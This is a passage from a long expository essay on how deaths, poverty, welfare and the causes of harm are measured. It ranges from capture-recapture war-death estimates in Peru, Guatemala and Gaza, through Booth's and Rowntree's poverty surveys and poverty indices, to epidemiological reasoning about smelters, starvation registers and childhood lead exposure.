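The national result did not hold everywhere. In Ayacucho, the worst-hit department, the researchers could not tell which side had killed more people. In Lima and its port, the state had killed more.

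The main weakness is that only 189 of the Shining Path's victims were on more than one list, too few for direct estimates in most regions. The researchers therefore estimated the deaths caused by the state and the Shining Path together, estimated the state's share alone, and subtracted. As a rough check, the two-list formula can be applied with the commission's records as one list and all other records as the second. It gives about 20,300 killings by the state, almost the published figure, and about 22,700 by the Shining Path, far below the published one. Both results are probably too low because they treat the whole country as a single stratum. The Shining Path's total is higher than the state's under both methods, but the size of the difference depends on the modelling.

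The economist Silvio Rendón criticized the subtraction in a 2019 article. He made direct estimates for the 9 of 59 strata that had enough data and extrapolated from them to the other 50. He estimated about 48,000 deaths in total, with the state again the main perpetrator.

*Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* (Ball, 2019) summarises a reply by Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, who had both worked on the 2003 study. They objected that the nine strata were unrepresentative because they were the places where several organisations had managed to record the Shining Path's killings. They also compared the two methods statistically and found that Rendón's performed worse. Their best argument is that Rendón's estimates were lower than the number of killings that interviewers had documented by then, and an estimate of all deaths can't be lower than a sound count of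 some of them. Ball conceded that the 2003 work could be improved.

He and Manrique-Vallier then did so with David Sulmont, another of the original team. They used newer methods and added a large list that the government had published in 2006, bringing the total to seven lists. Their conservative estimate was 58,234 deaths (56,741 to 61,289), and their more liberal one was 65,958 (61,462 to 75,387). The two intervals don't overlap, which is a sign that such intervals leave out much of the doubt about which model to use. Both estimates are below the 2003 figure of 69,280, which now looks somewhat high. They again found that the Shining Path had killed more people than the armed forces. That finding now has good support, though mainly from the people who first made it.

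### The Ixil estimate in court

In Guatemala the main dispute was whether the army had singled out an ethnic group. *The Statistics of Genocide*, by Ball and his colleague Megan Price in the statistics magazine CHANCE, describes how capture-recapture became evidence on this question. A truth commission in the late 1990s had its own interviews and two other collections of testimony, one from the Catholic Church and one from human rights groups. Ball and his colleagues used these to estimate that about 200,000 people had died or disappeared in 36 years of civil war. In the regions they compared, Mayans had died at five to seven times the rate of non-Mayans.

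A simple count of names could not have established that. Mayan families might have been more willing to talk to the interviewers, and part of the difference would then have come from reporting. Separate estimates for the two groups, each including unreported deaths, removed much of this problem.

In 2011 the attorney general, Claudia Paz y Paz, asked for a new analysis. She was preparing to try Efraín Ríos Montt, the general who had ruled Guatemala in 1982 and 1983, for genocide against the Maya Ixil. Ball and his colleagues added a fourth list, from a reparations programme, and tested the result against two likely objections. They discarded up to half of the records that came from only one source, in case witnesses had invented some of the victims. They also assumed that the 1981 census had missed up to 20 percent of Mayans, since an undercount would make the Mayan death rate look too high.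 A large difference between the two groups remained each time.

Ball testified for two hours on 12 April 2013. On 10 May the judges convicted Ríos Montt of genocide and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to 80 years in prison. He was the first former head of state to be convicted of genocide by a court in his own country. The judges accepted Ball's finding that the army killed 5.5 percent of the indigenous people of the Ixil area between April 1982 and July 1983, and wrote that his report "confirms, in numerical form, what the victims said". The prosecution relied on army plans and other witnesses for evidence of who gave the orders and why, which Ball's figure could not prove.

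Ten days later the Constitutional Court threw out the conviction because of procedural errors unrelated to the testimony. In 2015 another court ruled that Ríos Montt had dementia and could stand trial but not be sentenced. He died in April 2018 during the retrial. That September the judges found that the army had committed genocide against the Ixil, but they acquitted the remaining defendant, his former head of military intelligence.

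### Two estimates for Gaza

Researchers estimated deaths in Peru and Guatemala after the fighting had ended, but in Gaza researchers have tried to do so during a war. The Gaza Ministry of Health has published a running count since 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and the war began. Because Hamas governs Gaza, some critics suspected the ministry of inflating the figures. Others expected it to miss many deaths as hospitals stopped working and bodies lay under rubble.

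Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, applied capture-recapture to three lists: the ministry's hospital records, an online form on which families reported deaths to the ministry, and obituaries on social media. They fitted several models, each with different connections among the lists, and averaged the results.

*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports a household mortality survey, a method that needs no lists of the dead. Interviewers visit a sample of households and ask who was living in each household on a date before the war and what has happened to each person since. The researchers then scale the results up to the whole population. Ten pairs of interviewers visited 2,000 households in tents, shelters and surviving homes and asked about 9,729 people. They heard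 of 393 violent deaths, so each one represents about 190 in the final estimate.

| | Capture-recapture | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Period, from 7 October 2023 | To 30 June 2024 | To 5 January 2025 |
| Estimated violent deaths | 64,260 | 75,200 |
| 95 percent interval | 55,298–78,525 | 63,600–86,800 |
| Ministry's count for the period | 37,877 | About 49,090 |
| Ministry's shortfall | 41 percent | 35 percent |
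| Non-violent deaths | Not covered | 16,300, of which 8,540 above the normal level |

(The ministry's count in the first column comes from LSHTM's *Gaza*, a summary by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where the study's lead author works.)

The totals cover different periods, so the shortfalls are a better comparison. The intervals imply a shortfall of roughly 32 to 52 percent in the first study and 23 to 43 percent in the second. Spagat and colleagues see this as a rare case of two different methods confirming each other. The agreement carries some weight because the survey took no names from the ministry. The capture-recapture study is less independent of the official count, since two of its three lists came from the ministry. Spagat and colleagues also note that the intervals from its plausible models ranged from 47,457 to 88,332.

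The lists could have biased the estimate in either direction. A family whose relative was already in the hospital records might not have bothered with the online form, which would make the overlap between the lists too small and the estimate too high. If a whole family died together, nobody may have been left to fill in the form or post an obituary, which would make the estimate too low.

The published criticism of this study was mostly about issues other than its estimate of deaths. According to JNS's *‘Evidence of bias’ in journal piece on Gaza war deaths, scholars say* (2025), the physician Joel Zivot and several colleagues accused the researchers of bias against Israel and objected that death rates do not show whether a war is lawful. The legal objection is correct, but it is not a reason to doubt the estimate.

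The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the data analyst Mark Zlochin examined the survey's data, which Spagat and colleagues had made public, and published a critical letter in the same journal. AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* outlines their case, and Zlochin gave more detail in The Jewish Chronicle in July 2026. One team did about 8 percent of the interviews but recorded a quarter of the violent deaths. The households it visited averaged 3.7 members, compared with 5.5 in Gaza as a whole, and had far fewer children. A second team's households were smaller still. In one place the first team reported deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team working a few buildings away reported none. Location data suggested that interviewers had kept to main roads instead of covering their areas.

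Spagat and colleagues had noticed the first team's high death figures and explained that it had worked in heavily attacked areas and in three shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Leaving the team out lowered their estimate to 64,100, with an interval of 54,100 to 74,100, still entirely above the ministry's count. Zlochin left out both teams, and the estimate fell by more than a fifth, to below about 60,000. At that level, chance could explain the remaining gap with the ministry's count. But removing the teams that recorded the most deaths after seeing the results is also a form of selection, and it could make the estimate too low.

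An earlier complaint about main roads concerned a 2006 household survey in Iraq, which estimated about 601,000 violent deaths since the American-led invasion. A later survey of five times as many households, by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization, estimated 151,000 for almost the same period. Spagat, a leading critic of the first survey, and his colleagues argued that its interviewers had probably chosen too many homes near main streets, where car bombs and gunmen were more likely to strike. A few poorly chosen streets can distort a national total, because each death in the sample represents hundreds or even thousands outside it.

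Other weaknesses of the Gaza survey probably made its estimate too low. Interviewers couldn't enter the north, Gaza City or Rafah, where more than 400,000 people remained, so they had to rely on people who had fled. Spagat and colleagues calculate that higher mortality in those areas could raise their estimate by 7 to 27 percent. They also counted all the missing, an estimated 12,200 people, as alive, and had no way to interview households in which everyone had died. On the evidence so far, the ministry very probably undercounted violent deaths, but the 35 percent figure is much less certain.

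Any correction to the official count should account for uncertainty about the share of deaths recorded. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides reported deaths by a range of possible reporting rates instead of a single rate. If the ministry recorded 77 percent of violent deaths up to January 2025, the true number was about 63,800, and if it recorded 57 percent, the true number was about 86,100. The range draws on earlier studies, including the capture-recapture study, so the results are not a third independent check.

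The survey also contradicted some much higher estimates of non-violent deaths. A 2024 letter in *The Lancet* had suggested that deaths from disease, hunger and lack of care might be four times the number of violent deaths, and a group of doctors who had worked in Gaza claimed that more than 62,000 people had starved. Spagat and colleagues estimated 8,540 non-violent deaths above the normal level, and at most about 12,500. They warn that the proportion of non-violent deaths has probably risen since, because conditions became much worse after their interviews and international monitors declared a famine in Gaza City in August 2025. The reported death toll was more than 72,200 by 16 March 2026, according to *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* (2026), and neither study covers the fourteen months before that date.

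## Measuring poverty and welfare

Anyone who counts the poor must first decide how little a household can have before it counts as poor, a problem of definition that rarely arises in counting the dead. That choice can change the total more than any mistake in the counting. Victorian Britain usually avoided this problem by counting only people who received poor relief, the public help for the destitute, and readers took that number for the number who needed help. It fell from 5.7 percent of the population of England and Wales in 1850 to 2.9 percent in 1885. Bales argues in *Early Innovations in Social Research* that this reflected a cut in relief more than a fall in poverty.

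### Booth's streets and classes

Charles Booth, a Liverpool shipowner, set out in 1886 to get a better estimate of how many Londoners lived in poverty. The socialist Henry Hyndman had publicised an estimate that up to a quarter of them lived in extreme poverty. According to LSE's *Who was Charles Booth?*, Hyndman later recalled Booth telling him that this was a gross overstatement.

London's School Board employed visitors to list school-age children house by house. *Labour and Life of the People* (1889), by Booth, Potter and colleagues, drew on what 66 of these visitors in East London knew. Booth took notes street by street, covering 3,400 streets. A typical entry gave the parent's job, the number of children and a remark or two. One entry described a bricklayer with four children at school who had worked regularly until some stonework fell on him. Booth used the notes to sort about 909,000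 people into eight classes.

| Class | Description | Share of East London |
|---|---|---|
| A | Occasional labourers, "loafers" and "semi-criminals" | 1.2% |
| B | Casual earnings, very poor | 11.2% |
| C | Intermittent earnings, poor | 8.3% |
| D | Small regular earnings, poor | 14.5% |
| E | Regular standard earnings | 42.3% |
| F | Higher-class labour | 13.6% |
| G | Lower middle class | 3.9% |
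| H | Upper middle class | 5.0% |

Booth called a family of moderate size poor if it had a regular but bare income of about 18 to 21 shillings a week (20 shillings made a pound), and very poor if it had much less. Classes A to D made up 35.2 percent of the population. Leone Levi, a professor who heard Booth present his early results, thought a family on 20 shillings was not poor, while the *Pall Mall Gazette* doubted that Booth understood how hard even his better-paid families struggled.

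The visitors knew only the families with schoolchildren, about half the population, and Booth assumed that everyone else lived in much the same conditions. He expected them to be a little better off, because workers without children at school had lower expenses, but wrote that he preferred "to paint things too dark rather than too bright". The men who drew the slave ship *Brookes* had instead understated how bad conditions were, which gave sceptics less to attack. Booth's sample entries also seldom give a wage, so a family's class depended partly on the visitor's opinion of it. One visitor described a labourer as "a lazy vagabond". Booth's assistants checked the visitors' information against reports from charities and social workers, according to London Museum's *A street-level investigation into social class*.

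Booth used a rougher method for the rest of London, classifying whole streets instead of households, and estimated that 30.7 percent of all Londoners were poor. This was higher than Hyndman's estimate, which Booth had dismissed, but Hyndman's figure was for extreme poverty. Even in East London, Booth put only 12.4 percent of people in the two lowest classes.

His assistants also coloured a map street by street, from black for the lowest class, through two shades of blue for the poor, to yellow for the rich. The foreword to Vaughan's *Mapping Society* quotes *The Times*, which said the map drew "the curtain behind which East London had been hidden". Wealthy readers could see how close they lived to the nearest poor street.

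Booth also asked the visitors why 4,000 of the families were poor. They blamed low or irregular earnings for 55 percent of the very poor and 68 percent of the poor, and drink, idleness or thriftlessness for only 18 and 13 percent. Booth did not verify these answers, but they carry some weight because the visitors' notes were quick to complain about drinkers and idlers. The findings did not determine a remedy. Booth proposed moving class B into supervised labour colonies, which, as Bales points out, made little sense for the many widows in that class.

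### Rowntree's minimum

Seebohm Rowntree, whose family owned a cocoa works in York, wondered whether a provincial city had as much poverty as London. For *Poverty: A Study of Town Life* (1901), he sent investigators to nearly every working-class home in York in 1899. They recorded the housing, jobs and children of 11,560 families, or 46,754 people. Rowntree estimated most of the families' earnings from what he knew of local wages. He then calculated the smallest sum a family needed to stay physically healthy.

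Rowntree began with food. The American chemist Wilbur Atwater had estimated that a man doing moderate work needed 3,500 kilocalories a day. A Dr Dunlop had tested diets on Scottish prisoners and found that 82 percent of those of average size lost weight on 3,500 kilocalories, but only 24 percent did on 3,700. Rowntree still chose 3,500. He took his menus from new government rules for workhouses, the institutions that housed the destitute, and picked only the cheapest meals, which left out fresh meat. He priced the ingredients at what York's working families paid for them.

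For rent he used what each family paid, reasoning that poor people already economised on it. For clothing he asked working people the lowest price of each garment and how long it lasted. The weekly minimum for two parents and three children was as follows.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Food (3s. per adult, 2s. 3d. per child) | 12s. 9d. |
| Rent | 4s. 0d. |
| Clothing | 2s. 3d. |
| Fuel | 1s. 10d. |
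| Everything else | 10d. |
| **Total** | **21s. 8d.** |

The usual wage for a labourer in York was 18 to 21 shillings. A labourer with three young children therefore could not reach the poverty line even if he and his wife never wasted a penny. Rowntree wrote that a family living at the line could not take a bus, buy a newspaper, post a letter to a child who had left home, or give a child money for marbles, and the father could not miss one day's work.

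Rowntree called families with incomes below this minimum the primary poor. These families included 7,230 people, or 9.91 percent of the city. More than half of these people were in families whose main earner had regular work at low wages. Only 2.3 percent were in families whose main earner was out of work, though Rowntree did his survey during a boom. Raising the minimum by two shillings a week would have added 2,312 people to the total, an increase of almost a third.

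Rowntree identified a second group, the secondary poor, by a much looser method. These families earned enough to reach the minimum but spent part of the money on other things, whether useful or wasteful. Measuring this directly would have meant knowing what every household spent on drink and gambling, so the investigators instead noted homes with "obvious want and squalor", looked at the children's faces and clothes, and sometimes asked the neighbours whether a parent drank. They judged 20,302 people, or 27.84 percent of York's population, to be living in poverty. Rowntree subtracted the 7,230 in primary poverty and classed the remaining 13,072 as secondary poor.

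The subtraction is correct only if the investigators noticed every family in primary poverty. If some of those families kept a tidy house and passed as comfortable, the real total was higher. Other families may have lived in a slum because they liked the neighbourhood, and been wrongly counted as poor. Rowntree thought that such errors largely cancelled out but had no way to show it. According to Bradshaw's *Preface for the centennial edition of Poverty* (2000), he did not use the method in his later surveys.

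The total was close to Booth's 30.7 percent, and Rowntree concluded that a quarter or more of Britain's townspeople were probably poor. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two men's errors were not independent. Both had judged poverty largely by appearances, and Booth had advised Rowntree on his methods and read most of his proofs. The figure for primary poverty has better support. *Poverty in Edwardian Britain* (Gazeley and Newell, 2011) analysed household budgets from 1904 and found that at least 23 percent of people in urban working households fell below a minimum set by the statistician Arthur Bowley. Rowntree had found 15.46 percent of York's working class in primary poverty, so he probably did not exaggerate by picking an unusually poor town.

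A count on a single date also misses people who were poor earlier or will be later. Rowntree noticed that a labourer was typically poor as a child, better off once he and his siblings were earning, poor again when he had young children, better off when they went to work, and poor in old age. Many more than 7,230 people in York would therefore go short of food at some time in their lives.

### A harsh line for a hostile audience

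Later critics, notably the sociologist Peter Townsend, objected that people need more than food, fuel and shelter to take part in the life around them. In *Paradigms of Poverty* (1986), John Veit-Wilson replied that Rowntree knew this. Rowntree had identified the poor by their visible way of life, and used the minimum only to divide them into two groups. Veit-Wilson argued that Rowntree set the minimum so low to convince people who blamed poverty on the habits of the poor that some families could not afford enough food even with perfect housekeeping.

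The book supports this reading, since Rowntree told his readers that nobody could call his food standard too high. Booth saw the point at once, and wrote to him in 1901 that the York figures separated those who "conceivably might be" adequately fed, clothed and housed from those who "certainly could not". But persuasion was probably not Rowntree's only reason for basing the standard on physical health. Bradshaw thinks that Rowntree, as an employer, mainly worried that underfed people worked badly.

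A poverty line strict enough that nobody can call it generous leaves out most of what makes poverty bad. Rowntree used a fuller standard when he returned to York in 1936. According to a table in the University of Sussex's *Poverty among working-class households, 1899-1937*, only 6.8 percent of working-class households were in primary poverty by then, but 31.1 percent fell below what he called the human needs line. Someone who compared the old line in 1899 with the new one in 1936 would have concluded that poverty had doubled, although by the old standard it had fallen by more than half.

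Even researchers who try to keep the same poverty line can disagree about where it was. Around 1930 a team led by Hubert Llewellyn Smith, one of Booth's former assistants, repeated the London survey and found 9.8 percent of people in poverty. As Vaughan recounts, Colin and Christine Linsley later objected that the team had included Booth's class E, which Booth had placed above the line, and that the correct figure was 6 percent. Booth's description of a "decent independent life" was too vague to show who was right. Rowntree's list of prices was harsh, but another researcher could apply it again.

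### Pensions and school meals

A Liberal government came to power in December 1905. In 1906 Parliament allowed local authorities to provide school meals, and in 1908 it introduced a pension of up to five shillings a week for people over 70 with low incomes. Bradshaw writes that Rowntree's book immediately influenced the Liberals' reforms. Lawmakers certainly knew about the surveys. Winston Churchill, then a young Conservative MP, read *Poverty* in 1901 and wrote that it had greatly impressed him, and Rowntree later advised Liberal ministers.

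But both reforms had other causes. Germany had passed pension laws in 1889 and New Zealand in 1898, without a survey like Booth's. In Britain, Booth had campaigned for pensions since the early 1890s, and trade unionists had joined him. He wanted pensions for everyone, but the government chose a means test to save money. In the second edition of his book, in 1902, Rowntree added an estimate of what pensions would do for York because readers, evidently including some supporters of the campaign, had suggested it.

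Charities had been feeding schoolchildren for decades before 1906. The government took more interest after the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, when the army rejected so many recruits as unfit that ministers set up a committee on "physical deterioration". The committee recommended school meals in 1904, and a newly elected Labour MP introduced the bill. Rowntree's book also helped by showing that 4,215 of the 7,230 people in primary poverty were children, and that about half the men examined at recruiting stations in York, Leeds and Sheffield fell short of the army's standard.

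The surveys' findings are another reason not to give them too much credit for the reforms. Low wages were by far the biggest cause of primary poverty in York, and neither pensions nor school meals raised wages. Parliament did introduce minimum wages in 1909, through a bill that Churchill brought forward as a Liberal minister, but at first only for four badly paid trades. The social reformer Samuel Barnett was probably about right in 1902 when he said that the facts were "preparing the public mind for reforms". The facts made it hard to claim that all poor people could escape poverty by drinking less, previously a standard argument against spending public money on them.

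### Why a headcount misleads

A family a penny short of Rowntree's minimum counted the same as one that had almost nothing. Yet in his own tables, families whose main earner worked irregularly fell short by an average of 4s. 8d. a week, while those whose main earner was out of work fell short by 13s. 6¾d.

A headcount can even improve when the poorest person loses money. Suppose the poverty line is 10 and four people have incomes of 4, 9, 12 and 20. Two of the four are below the line, so the headcount is 50 percent. If the poorest person gives 1 to the next poorest, the incomes become 3, 10, 12 and 20, and the headcount drops to 25 percent.

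The economist Amartya Sen pointed out this fault in 1976 and argued that a poverty index should rise after such a transfer. In 1984 James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published a family of indices that is now standard:

P(α) = (1/N) × Σ [(z − y) / z]^α

Here N is the number of people in the population, z is the poverty line and y is a poor person's income. The sum includes only people below the line. The fraction is a person's shortfall as a share of the line, and α (alpha) sets how much extra weight the index gives to large shortfalls. When α is 0, every poor person counts as 1 and the formula gives the headcount. When α is 1, it gives the average shortfall. When α is 2, it squares each shortfall before averaging, so someone twice as far below the line counts four times as much.

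In the example, the two poor people start with shortfalls of 0.6 and 0.1, so the squared version of the index is (0.36 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.0925. After the transfer, only one shortfall remains, of 0.7, and the index rises to 0.49 / 4 = 0.1225.

| Index | Incomes 4, 9, 12, 20 | Incomes 3, 10, 12, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount (α = 0) | 50% | 25% |
| Average gap (α = 1) | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Squared gap (α = 2) | 0.0925 | 0.1225 |

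The choice of measure matters to a government with a poverty target to meet. If it has 1 to give away and wants to lower the headcount, it should give the money to the person on 9 rather than the person on 4. If it wants to lower the squared index, it should give the money to the person on 4, which reduces the index from 0.0925 to 0.065. Giving it to the person on 9 reduces the index only to 0.09.

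Setting α to 2 expresses a moral judgment that deep poverty is much worse than shallow poverty. No data can show that 2 is the right value, but someone who disagrees can try another and see what changes. The headcount also rests on a moral judgment, that only crossing the poverty line matters, but few people notice it because the result looks like a plain count.

### Sen's missing women

Poverty lines usually apply to households, so they can't show that a family feeds its sons better than its daughters. Sen found a sign of such neglect in population totals. In *More Than 100 Million Women Are Missing* (1990), he noted that Europe and North America had about 105 women for every 100 men, because women tend to live longer than men when both receive similar food and medical care. China, India and several other Asian countries had about 94 or fewer. At the Western ratio, a country with 100 million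 men and 94 million women should have 105 million women, so 11 million are missing. Sen estimated that more than 100 million women were missing across the affected countries, about half of them in China. He attributed the gap mainly to worse nutrition and health care for girls and women.

The result depends on what the ratio of women to men would be without discrimination. Wars had killed many European men and Europe's populations were older, which raised its share of women. The demographer Ansley Coale allowed for such differences in 1991 and estimated about 60 million missing women. This was far lower than Sen's figure but still an enormous loss that no list of victims had recorded.

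In 2005 the economist Emily Oster proposed a different cause for much of the gap. Some medical studies suggested that parents who carried the hepatitis B virus were more likely to have sons, and the virus was common in China. Oster calculated that the virus could explain about 45 percent of the missing women overall and about 75 percent in China. If she was right, many of these women had never been conceived, and nobody had neglected or killed them.

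Monica Das Gupta, a demographer at the World Bank, objected that in China the share of boys rose sharply among later children in families that had only daughters. Parents' desire for a son could explain that pattern, which a virus could hardly produce. Ming-Jen Lin and Ming-Ching Luoh then examined three million births in Taiwan and found that a mother's infection had almost no effect on the sex of her child. Infected fathers might still have had more sons, so Oster and three colleagues studied data from 67,000 people in China, about 15 percent of them carriers. They found no effect for either parent. In 2008 Oster publicly retracted her explanation in *Hepatitis B Does Not Explain Male-Biased Sex Ratios in China*.

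Sen's calculation showed that women were missing but not why, and the moral conclusion depended on the cause. Researchers could settle this dispute because Oster had made a claim precise enough to test, and she helped test it.

### Three dollars a day

The World Bank's international poverty line is today's most influential successor to Rowntree's. The Bank takes the national poverty lines of the world's poorest countries, converts them into dollars with the same purchasing power, and uses the median. In June 2025 it raised the line from $2.15 a day at 2017 prices to $3.00 at 2021 prices. Its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million.

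None of those 125 million people had become poorer. The line rose partly because of inflation, but also because several poor countries had raised their own poverty lines, often after improving their surveys of household consumption. The Bank recalculated earlier years by the new standard, so its figures still show the long fall in poverty since 1990. Comparing figures from an old report with those from a new one would be the same mistake as comparing Rowntree's two lines.

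### Scores for life satisfaction

Income is only a rough guide to how well someone's life is going. In many surveys, people now rate their own lives, usually from 0 to 10. Unlike cost-benefit analysis, this measures welfare without converting it into money. The *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by their average scores.

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang objected in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that such averages usually cannot show which of two groups is happier. An answer of 7 means more satisfaction than an answer of 6, but nobody knows how much more. If two people in one village both answer 6, and two people in another answer 4 and 7, the averages are 6 and 5.5, so the first village seems happier. But if the step from 6 to 7 is four times as large as each step below it, the 7 should count as 10. The same answers then give the second village an average of 7, which is higher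 than the first village's 6.

Bond and Lang reanalysed nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the relationship between national income and happiness. They reversed the standard result in each by stretching the happiness scale in ways they considered plausible. They also found evidence that different groups use the scale differently, so one person's "very happy" may be another's "pretty happy".

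Defenders reply that reversing a result often takes an extreme stretch of the scale, and that the scores predict what people do. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia. Those who gave low scores to their job, marriage or home were more likely to leave it later, and the likelihood changed fairly evenly from one step of the scale to the next. This is a form of calibration, and it makes very uneven steps less likely. It is good support for using the scores to follow the same people over time, but weaker support for ranking countries, where a difference of half a point may come from how people use the scale.

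## Tracing harm to its causes

Sen showed that women were missing, but other researchers had to study births and infections to rule out a virus as the cause. Epidemiology is the study of who in a population falls ill or gets hurt, and why. A family whose child struggles at school usually blames bad luck or thinks the child is slow, because it can't compare its case with thousands of others. Epidemiologists make that comparison, and sometimes they find a cause that somebody could remove.

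### Comparing rates

If parents in a town suspect that the lead smelter is making their children anaemic, researchers first define a case, such as a child under seven whose blood count is below a fixed level, so that everyone counts the same thing. They then compare the rate of cases among the town's children with the rate among similar children who live far from the smelter.

| | Children | Anaemic | Rate |
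|---|---|---|---|
| Near the smelter | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Far from the smelter | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |

The relative risk is the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, here 3% / 1% = 3. The attributable fraction is the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred at the unexposed rate:

(RR − 1) / RR = (3 − 1) / 3 = 2/3

The 30 cases near the smelter are therefore 20 more than the researchers would expect. Those 20 children make up two thirds of the cases near the smelter and 40 percent of the 50 cases in the whole town. Researchers estimate war deaths in a similar way, by subtracting the normal death rate from the wartime rate.

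No blood count shows which 20 children they are. The smelter's owner can tell each of the 30 families that their child might have been anaemic anyway, but he can't truthfully say that all 30 children would have been. Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in 1988 that the formula may even understate the damage, because a count of extra cases leaves out any of the other ten children whom the smelter made ill sooner than they would otherwise have been. Some American courts nevertheless treat a relative risk above 2 as evidence that an exposure probably caused a particular person's illness.

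The calculation is sound only if the smelter is the only difference that matters. Families near it may also be poorer and eat less iron, a problem epidemiologists call confounding. They deal with it by comparing poor families with other poor families, or by adjusting for income in a statistical model. They also have to consider whether the result could be due to chance, and whether doctors near the smelter test more children.

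### Hill's nine viewpoints

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped link smoking with lung cancer, listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. The table applies them to smoking.

| Viewpoint | Question | Smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much higher is the risk? | Smokers died of it nine to ten times as often as non-smokers |
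| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | By 1964, 36 studies had found the link |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one disease? | Only partly, since smokers also had more of other diseases |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Researchers recorded people's smoking, then waited to see who died |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Death rates rose with the number of cigarettes a day |
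| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Tobacco tar caused tumours in mice |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else is known? | Lung cancer became common after smoking did |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | Doctors who gave up smoking had lower death rates than those who continued |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? | Weak here; Hill's example was that after thalidomide, people should suspect other drugs taken in pregnancy sooner |

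Hill did not want anyone to add up the answers into a score. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes him denying that the items on his list were "hard and fast rules of evidence". Only temporality is indispensable, according to *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, since a cause has to precede its effect. Hill also wrote that repeating the same kind of study does not always add much. He gave more weight to similar results from quite different methods, whose errors are more likely to be independent. Researchers still use the list. *Acute hepatitis of unknown aetiology in children* applied it to three viruses that might have caused an unexplained liver disease.

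### Starvation in the death registers

England and Wales began to register the cause of every death in July 1837, and William Farr took charge of analysing the entries at the General Register Office. *Constructing vital statistics* (Eyler, 2002) describes him as a reformer who spent his career showing that industrial cities shortened lives. Farr's first analysis, in May 1839, covered 141,607 deaths from the second half of 1837. Coroners and others had attributed 63 of them to starvation. Farr added that hunger killed far more people, mostly by bringing on other diseases.

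Edwin Chadwick, the secretary of the Poor Law Commission, objected. He had helped design the Poor Law of 1834, which was meant to deny able-bodied people public help unless they entered a workhouse. Officials made workhouses unpleasant so that only desperate people would apply. Defenders of the law said nobody needed to starve under it. If 63 people had starved within six months, either officials had turned them away or the workhouse had frightened them off.

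Chadwick disputed the cases, arguing, for example, that some of the dead were babies who had lacked breast milk. He wanted the registers to name a specific disease, and he blamed most fever on filth and bad drainage. Farr wanted the registers to record lack of food as well, where it had led to the death.

The forms suited Chadwick. In 1837 the heads of the medical profession had asked doctors to supply only the name of the fatal disease, and the column had room for about ten words. If a labourer went hungry all winter, caught typhus and died, the registrar would record typhus. The entry would be accurate, but it would direct attention to his drains and away from his wages and the official who had refused him relief. The historian Christopher Hamlin argues in *Could You Starve to Death in England in 1839?* (1995) that disputes like this one helped narrow public health to sanitation, to the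 neglect of food and work.

Suppose the labourer would have survived typhus if he had been well fed, and would have survived his hunger if he had not caught typhus. Either better food or better drains would have saved him, so his death is wholly attributable to the lack of each. The attributable fractions of different causes can therefore add up to more than 100 percent, and anyone filling in a form with space for one cause has to choose. Farr's view of hunger has held up well, since historians have found that most famine victims die of infections. Modern death certificates solve part of the problem by letting doctors record a chain of causes, although few doctors would include a cause such as the refusal of poor relief.

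William Alison, a professor of medicine in Edinburgh, had argued that destitution did more than filth to spread fever. Chadwick answered in his 1842 report on sanitary conditions that labourers in rural Rutland were among the worst paid in the country, yet on average died at twice the age of factory workers in Manchester. *Edwin Chadwick and the Poverty of Statistics* (Hanley, 2002) shows that Chadwick collected these ages at death largely to win this argument.

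Farr soon pointed out that average age at death is a poor measure, because it leaves out the living. Suppose that in each of two towns, 10 percent of the children die each year, at about age 2, and 2 percent of the adults die, at about age 60. The first town has 500 children and 500 adults, so 50 children and 10 adults die, at an average age of 12. The second has 200 children and 800 adults, so 20 children and 16 adults die, at an average age of 28. The towns are equally healthy, but the first looks much deadlier because more children live there.

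Farr divided deaths by population. In the year from July 1837, about 30 of every 1,000 Londoners died, compared with about 20 of every 1,000 people in five south-western counties. The relative risk was 1.5, so a third of London's deaths were in excess of the number expected at the counties' rate. This comparison did not allow for age, but Farr later built life tables that did.

Hanley defends Chadwick by arguing that he had few other ways to compare the classes' chances of survival, because nobody had counted the living by social class. But even a perfect comparison of Manchester with Rutland would have shown only that something about Manchester was deadly, and could not have ruled out hunger as a cause.

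### Lead in children's teeth

Doctors had long known that large doses of lead can cause convulsions and kill children. Herbert Needleman, an American paediatrician trained in psychiatry, suspected that smaller doses slowed children's thinking without making them obviously ill. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, he began to wonder about this after meeting a likeable teenager in Philadelphia who had trouble with words and ideas.

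A blood test mainly shows recent exposure to lead. Lead accumulates in bone, but Needleman could not reasonably take bone samples from children, so he measured it in baby teeth, which also retain lead and fall out naturally. In 1972 he reported that 69 teeth from inner-city clinics in Philadelphia contained an average of 51.1 parts per million of lead, compared with 11.1 in 40 teeth from the suburbs.

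He and his colleagues then collected teeth from more than 2,100 young schoolchildren in Chelsea and Somerville, near Boston. For *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979), they tested 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels. The high-lead children's average IQ was more than 4 points lower, according to Valley News, and they also did worse on tests of attention and of understanding speech. None of the 39 other variables the researchers examined could explain the differences. Teachers rated the high-lead children worse on nine of eleven questions, such as whether a child was easily distracted.

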